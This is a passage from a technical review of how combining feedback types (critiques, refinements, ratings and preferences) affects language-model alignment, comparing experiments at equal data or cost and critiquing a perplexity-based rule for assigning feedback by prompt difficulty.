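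Their main experiments don't vary the amount of data, so the results can't distinguish a lower floor from a smaller spread. Part of their theoretical analysis suggests a smaller spread. A model that solves a fraction ε of its problems needs roughly 1/ε attempts to get a reliable signal from the score. On Binary Matrix, the untrained learner succeeded about once in a thousand attempts. Critiques make those successes arrive sooner, but a developer with enough computing power could wait for them.

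### Too little exploration

The maths plateau could have a similar cause. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the scores equal the group's average, and GRPO learns nothing from that problem. The models in the plateau experiments wrote four answers per problem, and even the best check-only version of Qwen2.5-7B-Base got all four wrong on about 29% of its training problems.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, four attempts will all fail 96% of the time, but 64 attempts will all fail only 53% of the time. More attempts per problem might therefore raise the plateau, even if the same automatic check remains the only feedback. More problems of the same difficulty wouldn't help in this way, because the model would get stuck on a similar share of them.

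A theoretical argument by Zhang and colleagues also fits this explanation. Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options each, and only one sequence is right. A model that learns only whether the whole solution is correct may have to try up to 100,000 sequences. If a critique points out the first wrong step, the model can fix one step at a time, in at most about 50 tries. Checking only the whole solution would still lead to the same answer eventually. In the simple model, critiques then reduce the spread, but a spread this large looks like a floor when the model gets only a few thousand tries.

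Their measurements support this, because Critique-GRPO kept the model's choices more varied during training than GRPO did. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses critiques, together with comparisons between attempts, to repair failed answers, and describes the benefit as better exploration. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, applied the idea to product recommendations. Recommending finance books to a fantasy reader and recommending fantasy books the reader already owns may get the same low score, although the two mistakes need different corrections. With feedback in words from a simulated user, their system tried a wider range of products and found more that scored well.

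### Knowledge from a stronger model

Critiques can also help by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so a critique could describe a method that the learner would never have found. The gains might then come from the stronger model, as with GPT-3.5's refinements in DAIF.

Zhang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by changing the critic. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 46.8% with critiques from a 405-billion-parameter model, 47.1% with critiques from GPT-4o and 48.0% with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write them. Qwen3-8B did almost as well with its own critiques (68.1%) as with GPT-4o's (68.3%). A stronger critic was therefore unnecessary in these experiments. The results also make exploration a more likely explanation, since a model's critiques of its own answers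 can't add knowledge the model lacks.

The critic still has to be right about whether an answer is correct. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, training became unstable and performance fell. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even wrong ones. If a critic consistently makes the same mistake, adding its critiques could increase the error that remains even with ample data.

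### Learning curves outside maths

The maths results are hard to extend to human preferences because in maths the answer check defines success. A critique there can help the model find the right answer, but it can't add information about what the developer wants. With preferences, a critique can add this information by explaining why someone chose one response over another. If choices alone leave out some of what people want, collecting more of them would not remove the resulting error, and the maths experiments can't test whether this happens.

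The story-writing results are more relevant, since stories have no single correct answer. Self-distillation scored 8.80 on LitBench, compared with 6.83 for ordinary GRPO. But language models produced both the critiques and the scores, so the critiques used in training may have contained information about what the scoring model tends to reward.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) measured how much developers can reduce expert supervision on tasks without clear right answers. A language model played the expert and gave feedback in words, which the researchers used to improve a reward model in two ways. Fine-tuning the reward model closed all or nearly all of the targeted performance gap with up to 20 times less expert data. Putting the feedback in the reward model's prompt used up to 50 times less expert data but closed only about a third of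 the gap.

In the simple model's terms, putting feedback in the prompt gives a small spread and a high floor, so it suits a developer who can collect very few expert judgements. Fine-tuning reached roughly the target level with less data, which is evidence of a smaller spread but not of a lower floor. The study covered only two tasks and two sets of models.

*EnGRICH* (2026) is closest to Yu and colleagues' claim because it uses preference data and critiques written by people. It trains reward models that write an evaluation before choosing between two answers. The researchers used the same 60,000 preference pairs each time and added human critiques for none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of them. The reward models improved even with few critiques, apparently because they learned criteria they could apply to the pairs without critiques.

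So human critiques can add something to a fairly large set of preferences. But the experiment varied the number of critiques, not the number of pairs, and 60,000 pairs may not be enough for the preference-only curve to flatten. Repeating it with 600,000 pairs, with and without the same 12,000 critiques, would be a much better test. If the advantage from adding critiques shrank towards zero, they would only have been making up for missing comparisons. If it stayed about the same while the preference-only curve flattened, Yu and colleagues' original claim would have its first direct support from human preferences.

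## Several types against one at equal data or equal cost

Human critiques improved the reward models in the EnGRICH experiment, but a developer who pays for 12,000 critiques could have bought more preferences instead. A second type of feedback is worth buying only if it helps more than spending the same money on the first.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts with two answers each. Rating every answer takes 2,000 judgements and comparing the answers takes 1,000, so doing both takes 3,000. If a model trained on both does better than one trained on ratings alone, the reason may be that it learned from 50% more judgements.

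A developer can make a fair comparison between a mixture of feedback types and a single type in three ways, each of which answers a different question. Using the same answers shows whether comparisons add information that the ratings lack. Using the same number of judgements shows whether the model learns more per judgement from a mixture. Spending the same amount shows whether the mixture is worth buying, but the developer has to know what each type costs. Yu and colleagues' Random run used as many pairs as the single-type runs, while their Full run used three times as many.

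Scores that developers publish after each stage of training have the same problem. Adding preferences after demonstrations, or automatic checks after preferences, also adds prompts, judgements and computing time, any of which could explain an improvement. To attribute the improvement to the new type of feedback, the developer would need to train another model with the same resources on more of the earlier type.

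A comparison of feedback types should also use the same annotators throughout. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on English preferences from one company's annotators and another on multilingual preferences from a different company's. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice small errors, the two models scored 79.9% and 82.4%. A model trained on both sets scored 78.5%, and it also did worse than either on JudgeBench. All the feedback was of one type, so the lower scores came from differences in the annotators, their instructions or the prompts. If one company had supplied ratings and the other preferences, the researchers could easily have blamed the feedback types.

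### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kept both the answers and the annotators nearly the same. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two answers. They rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the ratings, on the preferences, or on one and then the other. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. In some runs, they multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference.

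| Feedback used in training | RewardBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then preferences with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |
| Preferences weighted by strength, then ratings | 92.2 |

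Ratings and preferences did about equally well alone, provided the loss used the strength of the preferences. The best combination beat ratings alone by 0.7 points. The run with converted ratings, a useful control, had the same two stages of training but no new judgements, and it gained nothing. The preferences therefore seem to have contained information that the ratings lacked.

Tied ratings are the likely source. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale doesn't record such differences, so converting the ratings into pairs can't recover them.

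Training on preferences and then on ratings did worse than training on ratings alone, but this is weak evidence about the order in which developers should collect feedback. The preference-trained model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, while the ratings ranged from 0 to 4. The second stage therefore began with very large errors, which may have undone much of what the model had learned.

The 0.7-point lead is also fragile. With the ordinary loss, adding preferences to the ratings lowered the score slightly. For each setup, the researchers tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of the model and reported the highest RewardBench score. Choosing the best version on the test itself inflates the score by chance, and the amount can differ between setups. The combined run also used more judgements than either single-type run, so it doesn't show that a mixture is better at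 equal cost.

RewardBench has also become less useful as a test. In their later work, Wang and colleagues advise against using it because the best models score above 95% and some of its pairs contain clues to the correct answer. For example, the correct solutions to its maths problems put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect ones mark it differently. On RM-Bench, the released version of the combined model scored 70.7%, while a model trained only on the preferences scored 77.3%. On JudgeBench, the combined model scored 66.9% and the preference-only model 68.6%. The preference-only model started from the newer Llama-3.3, which may explain its lead, but these results don't show a benefit from combining feedback types.

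Annotators had also explained their preferences in writing, but these explanations did not help. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write an explanation and then name the better answer, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench. A model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. This fits the HelpSteer3 analysis, in which adding comments to a preference did little to help identify the majority's choice. EnGRICH had better results with human critiques, but it used 60,000 pairs, compared with about 6,600 in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues warn that their explanations were free-form and that a larger or more structured set might lead to a different conclusion.

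Mathematically, ratings should help a model rank answers. If a model predicts every answer's true score to within 0.2, it estimates the gap between two answers to within 0.4, so it correctly orders any pair whose true scores differ by more than that. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) generalizes this argument, showing that reducing the average squared error on ratings also lowers an upper bound on ranking errors. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs with closer scores, for which a direct comparison is most useful.

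This argument assumes that ratings and preferences measure the same underlying quality. If people use different standards when they rate answers and when they compare them, a model can predict the ratings perfectly and still rank answers in an order that contradicts the comparisons.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often ratings and comparisons conflict. They had Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions, then collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, pairwise comparisons of the same answers. They counted a pair as consistent if the ratings and the direct comparison favored the same answer or were both ties.

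| Result | People, 500 pairs (%) | GPT-3.5-turbo, 42,000 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| A tie in one type and a winner in the other | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| Opposite winners | 14.2 | 8.9 |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, both when people gave the feedback and when GPT-3.5 did. Given how common ties and wins were, they would have agreed by chance on about 33% of the human pairs and 38% of GPT-3.5's, only slightly less than they actually did.

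Most disagreements involved a tie, which may just mean that one type of feedback is sensitive to smaller differences. Opposite winners are a more serious problem. Among the pairs that had a winner under both types, the winners differed in 34% of cases with human feedback and 38% with feedback from GPT-3.5.

Part of this is noise. When Bansal and colleagues checked human comparisons against the majority verdict of three other people, agreement was only 62.7%, even with half credit when one side called a tie. Answers with inconsistent feedback also tended to be closer in quality. But they found differences in standards too. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down heavily, partly because they thought it didn't follow the instructions.

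The HelpSteer2 annotators were far more consistent. The strength of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the gap between the two answers' helpfulness ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They had detailed guidelines, and the researchers filtered out large disagreements, as they later did for HelpSteer3. But the annotators compared the answers right after rating them, so they may have chosen the answer they had just rated higher. For careful annotators who work independently, the disagreement between feedback types probably lies between these two results.

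Such disagreement can make pooling harmful. If a developer converted the human ratings in Bansal's data into pairs and added them to the direct comparisons, about a quarter of the new pairs would contradict an existing comparison. Two opposite judgments of the same pair cancel out, so the model learns nothing from them about which answer is better.

Random contradictions mostly slow learning, but those caused by different standards don't average out. If raters consistently score dense answers low and comparers consistently prefer them, whether the trained model favors dense answers will depend on how many pairs came from each group. Bansal and colleagues did not train a model on pooled feedback, so this harm is an inference from their data.

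Wang and colleagues measured a loss in performance from converting ratings into comparison pairs. They trained language models with DPO, either on the HelpSteer2 preferences or on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the model trained on preferences scored 40.4. The model trained on converted ratings scored 32.6, which was worse than the starting model's 38.1. Ratings may be good data for training a model that predicts ratings but poor data for making comparison pairs.

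The disagreement between feedback types also affects how researchers should test models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and one on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating each separately.

| How people judged the answers | Gain over Alpaca from rating-trained reward model (points) | Gain over Alpaca from comparison-trained reward model (points) |
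|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating them | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Training on comparisons worked much better when people judged the results by comparing them, but had no advantage when people judged by rating them. Most tests of alignment methods, including RewardBench and the human evaluation of DAIF, use comparisons, so they may favour models trained on comparisons. A fair test of several types of feedback would need both comparisons and ratings, or a measure that resembles neither, such as whether users completed their task.

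The two types of feedback didn't cost the same in this experiment either. The researchers paid OpenAI $150 for the ratings and $600 for the comparisons, partly because they asked for each comparison twice, with the answers in both orders. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, which the reward model couldn't use, so the two models trained on similar numbers of usable judgements.

### The price of a critique

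The difference in annotation time is larger for critiques. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), the same annotator compared two model-written summaries, wrote a critique of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. In a timed sample, a comparison took 62 seconds on average, a critique 183 and an ideal summary 196.

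The researchers used each type of feedback in a way that suited it. To use the critiques, they had an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 rewrite each summary five times based on the annotator's comment and pick the rewrite that followed the comment best. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on the chosen rewrites. To use the comparisons, they trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following version. The combined method used the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the GPT-3 fine-tuned on the rewrites.

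Human evaluators ranked the results together with human-written summaries of the same posts. The hours below come from multiplying the average times by 5,000.

| Feedback used | Win rate against human summaries (%) | Annotation time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal summaries | 35.4 | 272 |
| Critiques | 36.0 | 253 |
| Comparisons | 45.1 | 85 |
| Critiques and comparisons | 50.8 | 339 |

Comparisons were the best single type and by far the cheapest, although picking from 64 summaries takes more compute every time the model is used. Adding critiques raised the win rate by another 5.7 points. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that a model learns different things about human preferences from the two types and that the benefits can add up.

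However, the combination took four times as much annotation time as comparisons alone. In the 339 hours it took, the annotators could have made nearly 20,000 comparisons, but nobody tested a reward model trained on that many. The reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 53% with 100 comparisons to 67% with 1,000 and 73% with 5,000, so it was still improving. But two annotators agreed on only 70% of comparisons in a small check, so the reward model may have been close to the best score that such noisy labels allow.

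The experiment also does not control for which model wrote the 64 summaries. In a separate evaluation without the reward model, the instruction-following GPT-3's summaries beat human summaries 22.5% of the time. The original GPT-3 won 27.3% of the time after fine-tuning on that model's unrevised summaries, and 31.3% after fine-tuning on the rewrites. More than half of the improvement therefore came without human feedback. Part of the combined method's lead over comparisons alone may also come from fine-tuning itself. Letting the reward model choose among summaries from the model trained on unrevised text would have separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of the rewrites.

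The critiques improved the rewrites. Evaluators preferred a rewrite to the original 59.4% of the time when the model simply tried again, and 63.9% of the time when it had a critique to follow. That 4.5-point difference is smaller than the gain from trying again, and is a modest improvement for three minutes of an annotator's time. The model was weak by current standards and addressed the critique's most important point in only about half of its rewrites, so a modern model would probably improve more with the same critiques.

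### Dividing a fixed budget

None of these experiments gave the single-type runs the same budget as the combined run, but a simple calculation shows what the result at equal cost depends on. Suppose the budget is 1,000, a comparison costs 1 and a label costs 5. Judgements scatter around the true value with a variance (the average squared distance from that value) of 4 for a comparison and 1 for a label. Averaging n independent judgements of the same type divides the variance by n.

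If both types measure the same quantity, the developer should buy whichever gives more precision (the inverse of variance) per unit of money. A comparison has a precision of 1/4 and a price of 1, so it gives 1/4 per unit. A label has a precision of 1 and a price of 5, so it gives 1/5, and all the money should go to comparisons. Although a label is much more accurate than a comparison, each one the developer buys makes the final estimate slightly worse because the same money would have bought five comparisons.

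The answer changes if each type measures a different quantity, such as how pleasant an answer is and whether it is safe, and the developer cares equally about both. The aim is then to minimise

4/n + 1/m, where n + 5m = 1,000

with n comparisons and m labels. An extra unit of money lowers the first term by about 4/n² if it goes to comparisons and the second by about 1/(5m²) if it goes to labels. At the best split these are equal, because otherwise the developer could gain by moving money from one to the other. In general, the best number of each type is proportional to

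√(variance / cost)

This is 2 for comparisons and about 0.447 for labels, which gives about 472 comparisons and 106 labels.

| Comparisons | Labels | Variance if both measure the same quantity | Total variance if they measure different quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0040 | No limit |
| 800 | 40 | 0.0042 | 0.0300 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.0044 | 0.0180 |
| 472 | 106 | 0.0045 | 0.0179 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.0048 | 0.0263 |
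| 0 | 200 | 0.0050 | No limit |

Spending everything on one type of feedback is best in one case and useless in the other, because the developer learns nothing about the second quantity. The exact split matters much less. Dividing the money equally would buy 500 comparisons and 100 labels, which is almost as good as the best split.

The square root also means that when a type of feedback is more expensive, the best split includes fewer judgements of that type but doesn't spend a smaller share of the budget on them. If labels cost 20 each instead of 5 and the budget stayed at 1,000, the best split would be about 309 comparisons and 35 labels. The developer would buy about a third as many labels as before but spend about 691 on them instead of 528.

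Real feedback types usually overlap, and one may be biased. Suppose both types measure the same quantity, but comparisons come out too high by 0.05 on average because annotators like long answers. The squared error of 1,000 comparisons is then 0.0040 + 0.05² = 0.0065, which is worse than the 0.0050 from 200 labels. With a hundred times the budget, the random errors almost vanish but the bias stays, so the comparisons' squared error is about 50 times the labels'. A cheap but biased type can therefore suit a small project but not a large one.

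A few labels can reveal such a bias, so a developer may want both types even when they are supposed to measure the same thing. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a budget between the two in such a setting. A researcher wants to estimate some quantity from a large collection of items, and two AI models have guessed each item's true value for free. The researcher can pay a person 1 unit to say which guess is closer, or pay more for the true value, which also shows which guess is closer.

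If the guesses for an item are 2 and 4, for example, a preference for 4 shows that the true value is above 3, but not whether it is 3.5 or 6. Without any true labels, the estimate can therefore stay wrong no matter how many preferences the researcher buys. Labels are always necessary in this setting, while preferences are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, works as follows:

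1. The researcher starts with a small set of labelled items and uses it to estimate how informative a label or a preference would be for each kind of item.
2. The method gives every other item a probability of getting a label, a preference or neither, chosen to make the final estimate's variance as small as the budget allows.
3. The researcher collects the feedback and combines it with the free guesses, correcting for the fact that some items were more likely than others to get a label.

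Dong and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard conditions, their estimate reaches the lowest variance possible in this setting. They also prove that it is never worse than a natural baseline strategy, even if the models used to choose items are poor. This guarantee is stronger than that of the simple rule above, because the method decides item by item and doesn't need the variances in advance.

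The method was tested in simulations and on online requests that people had scored for politeness. The aim was to estimate how politeness relates to hedging, the use of phrases such as "I think" or "perhaps". GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 guessed the scores. For a given budget, the method estimated the relationship more precisely than the baseline strategies did.

This supports buying a mixture of feedback types to estimate a statistic, which is a different task from training a language model. The developer of a reward model needs it to rank answers correctly that nobody has judged yet, and has no single number whose variance could guide the spending.

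The preferences in the politeness test were also artificial. Dong and colleagues calculated them from the human scores by checking which guess was closer, so a preference could never contradict a label. Real annotators would sometimes pick the wrong guess, which would make preferences less informative than the method assumes. But a preference calculated from a label also adds nothing once the label is known, whereas the HelpSteer2 annotators could often prefer one of two answers with the same rating. For feedback like theirs, a method that assumes preferences follow from labels could spend too little on preferences.

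## The argument for assigning feedback by difficulty

A developer who collects several types of feedback must decide which prompts get which type. Dong and colleagues chose for each item by estimating how informative a label or a preference would be. Yu and colleagues used a simpler rule based on perplexity, assigning critiques to easy prompts, refinements to medium ones and preferences to hard ones.

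This rule was justified in 2023 with a theory of how children learn and in 2025 with a calculation of information gain. Neither justification is very convincing, although the rule beat every alternative it was tested against.

### What a learner can do with help

The first justification comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who compared what a child can solve alone with what the child can solve "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peers". He called the distance between the two the zone of proximal development. He adds that the zone contains abilities that are still maturing, in a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*.

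Yu and colleagues use this to divide tasks into three kinds. A student who can solve a task alone needs only concise guidance, so the model gets a critique. A student who needs help to solve it may struggle to absorb subtle suggestions, so the model gets a refinement. If the task is beyond the student even with help, advice on a wrong answer may achieve nothing, so the model learns from preferences between possible answers.

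Vygotsky's theory supports only part of this. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017 translation), he criticises the view that teaching has to wait until a child's abilities have matured. He discusses when teaching helps but doesn't compare forms of feedback. *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic* describes the practical lesson as directing help at emerging abilities instead of fully formed ones. For a language model, that would mean giving most of the feedback to the medium prompts, but the rule gives a third to each group. Yu and colleagues themselves added the link between each group and a type of feedback.

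Finding a learner's zone also requires offering help and seeing whether it improves the answer. Perplexity can't show this because it describes an answer that Vicuna wrote without help. Yu and colleagues could have looked for the zone directly, since they collected a critique for every prompt and had Vicuna rewrite every answer. The easy group would then contain the prompts that Vicuna answered well the first time, the medium group those where only the rewrite was good, and the hard group those where both answers were bad.

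The preprint illustrates the analogy with six examples scored by OpenAssist, two from each group. The table shows four of them, with the score gap between the two answers in each pair.

| Prompt | Group | Gap in critique pair | Gap in refinement pair | Gap in preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in the War of 1812 | Easy | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Why people feel inferior | Medium | 1.19 | 2.15 | 1.08 |
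| Summary of a post about a break-up | Medium | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Summary of a post about a girlfriend's doubts | Hard | 0.12 | 0.58 | 1.62 |

In every row, the type of feedback that the rule assigns has the widest gap. These examples were chosen to make a point, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest a reason for the rule that has nothing to do with students. When a model is unsure, it spreads its probability over many answers. Two answers to the same prompt then tend to differ more in quality, and the model can learn more from a preference between them. When the model is sure, its two answers may be nearly the same. Yu and colleagues notice this pattern too.

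The examples can't properly test this explanation. In the preprint, the second answer in each preference pair came from the larger Vicuna-13B, so a wide gap may only mean that the larger model did better. Critiques barely improved either summary, even the one in the medium group, which suggests that the task may matter more than the difficulty.

### How the journal version measures information gain

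The second justification starts from a pair of answers and asks how certain the model is about which one is better. Yu and colleagues take this from the probability π that Vicuna gives each answer:

p = π(winner) / [π(winner) + π(loser)]

If Vicuna is three times as likely to write the winner as the loser, then p is 0.75. This treats how likely a model is to write an answer as its belief that the answer is better. The uncertainty in that belief is its entropy, in bits:

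H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

The calculation then needs the same quantity for an ideal model, which Yu and colleagues take from the theory behind DPO. That model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old one times exp(R/β), where R is OpenAssist's score for the answer and β is the weight of the drift penalty. Dividing the winner's new probability by the loser's leaves

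q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × exp(d), where d = [R(winner) − R(loser)] / β

Here q is the ideal model's belief that the winner is better. The information gain is the drop in uncertainty from one model to the other:

information gain = H(p) − H(q)

Suppose the winner's reward is higher by 2 in units of β, so d = 2 and exp(d) is about 7.39. The result then depends on where Vicuna started. For comparison, the last column gives the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one, which measures how far the belief moved.

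| Vicuna's belief in the better answer (p) | Ideal model's belief (q) | H(p) | H(q) | Information gain (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.99 | −0.52 | 0.59 |

In the last row, Vicuna is confident and wrong. The odds on the better answer rise from 1 to 9 to 0.82 to 1, which leaves the ideal model close to undecided. The formula gives this pair a negative value because the ideal model is less certain than Vicuna was, even though a developer would presumably want this pair most, since it corrects a confident mistake. With p at 0.1, the gain is positive only if d is above about 4.4. The pair in the second row scores far higher, although it mostly confirms Vicuna's existing ranking. The KL divergence puts the two pairs in the opposite order.

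It is normal for evidence to make someone less certain, so the change in their certainty is a poor measure of how much they learned.

### What the robotics measure does differently

Yu and colleagues took the idea from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, where a robot chooses which questions to ask a person. That robot doesn't have a single ideal model. It considers many rewards that the person might have, and calculates

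information gain = uncertainty about the person's answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward

The paper gives an example with two questions, each with two answers that the robot thinks equally likely. In the first, the options are equally good whatever the person wants, so the person chooses at random. Knowing the reward wouldn't help the robot predict the answer, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the second, half of the possible rewards make one option almost certain and the other half make the other almost certain. Knowing the reward would let the robot predict the answer almost perfectly, so the gain is close to 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

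Both terms cover the same set of possible rewards, which guarantees the gain is never negative. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) averages in the same way, over the responses the user might give. Yu and colleagues replaced the average with one ideal model and lost the guarantee. Their quantity has the same name as the robotics measure, but it isn't mutual information. Evidence for the robotics measure doesn't automatically apply to it.

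They also cite Palan (2019), *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, for the claim that information gain is superior. That paper found that combining demonstrations and preferences was much more efficient than a standard preference-based method, which is evidence for adding demonstrations. *Asking Easy Questions* is the better source for the claim because it compares information gain with an older way of choosing questions. It proves that the older method's ideal question is one whose options are all identical, from which the robot would learn nothing.

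Bıyık and colleagues also subtract the cost of each question from its gain, and the robot stops asking when every question's cost exceeds its gain. Yu and colleagues leave cost out. That may not matter much when GPT-3.5 supplies all the feedback, but in Scheurer and colleagues' study, people took about three times as long to write a critique as to compare two answers. A developer with human annotators could therefore do better to buy preferences for easy prompts, even if critiques are the most informative type of feedback for them.

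The robotics work is a poor precedent for the rule for another reason. Bıyık and colleagues used preferences last, to settle the details after demonstrations had provided a rough estimate of the reward. DAIF does nearly the reverse and uses preferences for the prompts on which the model is least certain. The uncertainty in the robotics work is about what the person wants, while in DAIF it is about what to write, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

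### The pilot with 500 prompts

A developer needs both answers and their scores to apply the formula, so can't use it to choose a type of feedback before collecting it. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a pilot. They collected all three types of feedback for 500 prompts outside the training set, calculated the information gain of every pair, plotted it against perplexity and divided the prompts into thirds.

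Critiques came out slightly ahead on the third of prompts with the lowest perplexity, refinements on the middle third, and preferences on the highest third. Yu and colleagues attribute each result to a different part of the formula: critique pairs had a higher H(p), refinement pairs had a lower H(q), and preferences probably did well because sampling two answers produced more informative pairs. They show the results as scatter plots without averages or margins of error, so a reader can't tell how large the differences were, and with about 167 prompts in each third, a slight lead may not mean much.

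The paper also leaves open some choices that could change the result, including how to handle length. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences per token compound. Suppose two answers have 100 tokens each, with average token probabilities (geometric means) of 0.75 for the winner and 0.70 for the loser. The winner is then about 990 times as probable, p is 0.999, and H(p) is only 0.01 bits, which leaves almost no uncertainty to remove. If the developer adjusts for length by using the averages instead, p is 0.52 and H(p) is nearly 1 bit.

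The formulas use the probability of the whole answer, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting for length. Without an adjustment, Vicuna would have counted as almost certain about most pairs, often just because one answer was longer. With one, p would have been close to 0.5 for most pairs, and the gain would have depended almost entirely on the difference between OpenAssist's scores. In either case, the gain doesn't seem to measure what a model has left to learn.

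The choice of β also matters, and the paper gives no value for it. In the War of 1812 example, OpenAssist scored Vicuna's rewrite 0.96 above its first answer. If Vicuna's belief in the rewrite was 0.1, the information gain would be −0.30 bits with β = 1 and +0.46 bits with β = 0.1. The same critique could therefore look harmful or very useful depending on β, which is unrelated to the critique.

Part of the difference between the types may also come from how Yu and colleagues generated the answers. In critique and refinement pairs, the losing answer is Vicuna's first, which it wrote by choosing the most probable token at each step. Vicuna will usually assign that answer a higher probability than a rewrite, so p tends to be below 0.5, as in the last row of the table. Preference pairs contain two sampled answers, so neither has this advantage.

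### Six ways to assign three types

The rule could still be right despite its poor justification, and there is also direct evidence for it. Yu and colleagues kept the three perplexity groups and trained models with every possible assignment of the three feedback types, one type per group. All the models therefore had the same amount of each type. The scores come from OpenAssist.

| Easy | Medium | Hard | PPO | DPO |
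|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Refinement | Preference | 0.836 | 1.010 |
| Preference | Critique | Refinement | 0.804 | 0.890 |
| Critique | Preference | Refinement | 0.765 | 0.858 |
| Refinement | Critique | Preference | 0.659 | 0.787 |
| Preference | Refinement | Critique | 0.639 | 0.665 |
| Refinement | Preference | Critique | 0.627 | 0.704 |

The proposed order ranked first with both PPO and DPO. The two methods also produced the same top four in the same order, which would happen about once in 360 times if the rankings were random. Random variation in training therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, although both methods used the same feedback, so any quirks in it would affect both.

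With both methods, three of the five alternatives scored below training on preferences alone (0.731 and 0.798). A developer who assigns feedback types by a bad rule can therefore do worse than one who doesn't combine them.

The learning analogy doesn't easily explain the runner-up, which puts every type in a different group from the one Yu and colleagues propose. Easy prompts get preferences, which are reserved under the analogy for tasks that a student can't solve even with help, and hard prompts get refinements. Three other assignments keep one type in its proposed group, and all did worse than the runner-up. If the analogy were right about each group, an assignment that got one group right should generally beat one that got none right.

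Averaging the two runs in which a group received a given type shows which placements mattered:

| Group | Critiques, PPO / DPO | Refinements, PPO / DPO | Preferences, PPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.78 |
| Medium | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.78 |
| Hard | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.90 |

Critiques did best on easy prompts and clearly worst on hard ones. On medium prompts, critiques and refinements did about equally well. On hard prompts, refinements did slightly better than preferences with PPO and slightly worse with DPO, so the case for using preferences rather than refinements on hard prompts is weak.

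Most of the pattern is that assignments do worse when they use critiques for hard prompts or refinements for easy ones. The three best assignments avoid both, and each of the three worst includes at least one. The analogy can explain why critiques are a poor choice for hard prompts, since a critique is no use to a model that can't act on it. It is less able to explain why refinements are a poor choice for easy ones. A student who can already solve a problem may not need to see an improved solution, but seeing one shouldn't do much harm.

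The scores for individual tasks are harder to explain. Under the runner-up assignment, 92% of the summarisation prompts got refinements, and the model trained with DPO scored 0.924 on summaries. A model trained on refinements for every prompt scored 0.562. The two models got almost the same feedback on summaries and differed mainly in the feedback on conversations and questions. So rewritten summaries can't simply be bad training data, although the comparison with random mixing seemed to suggest they were.

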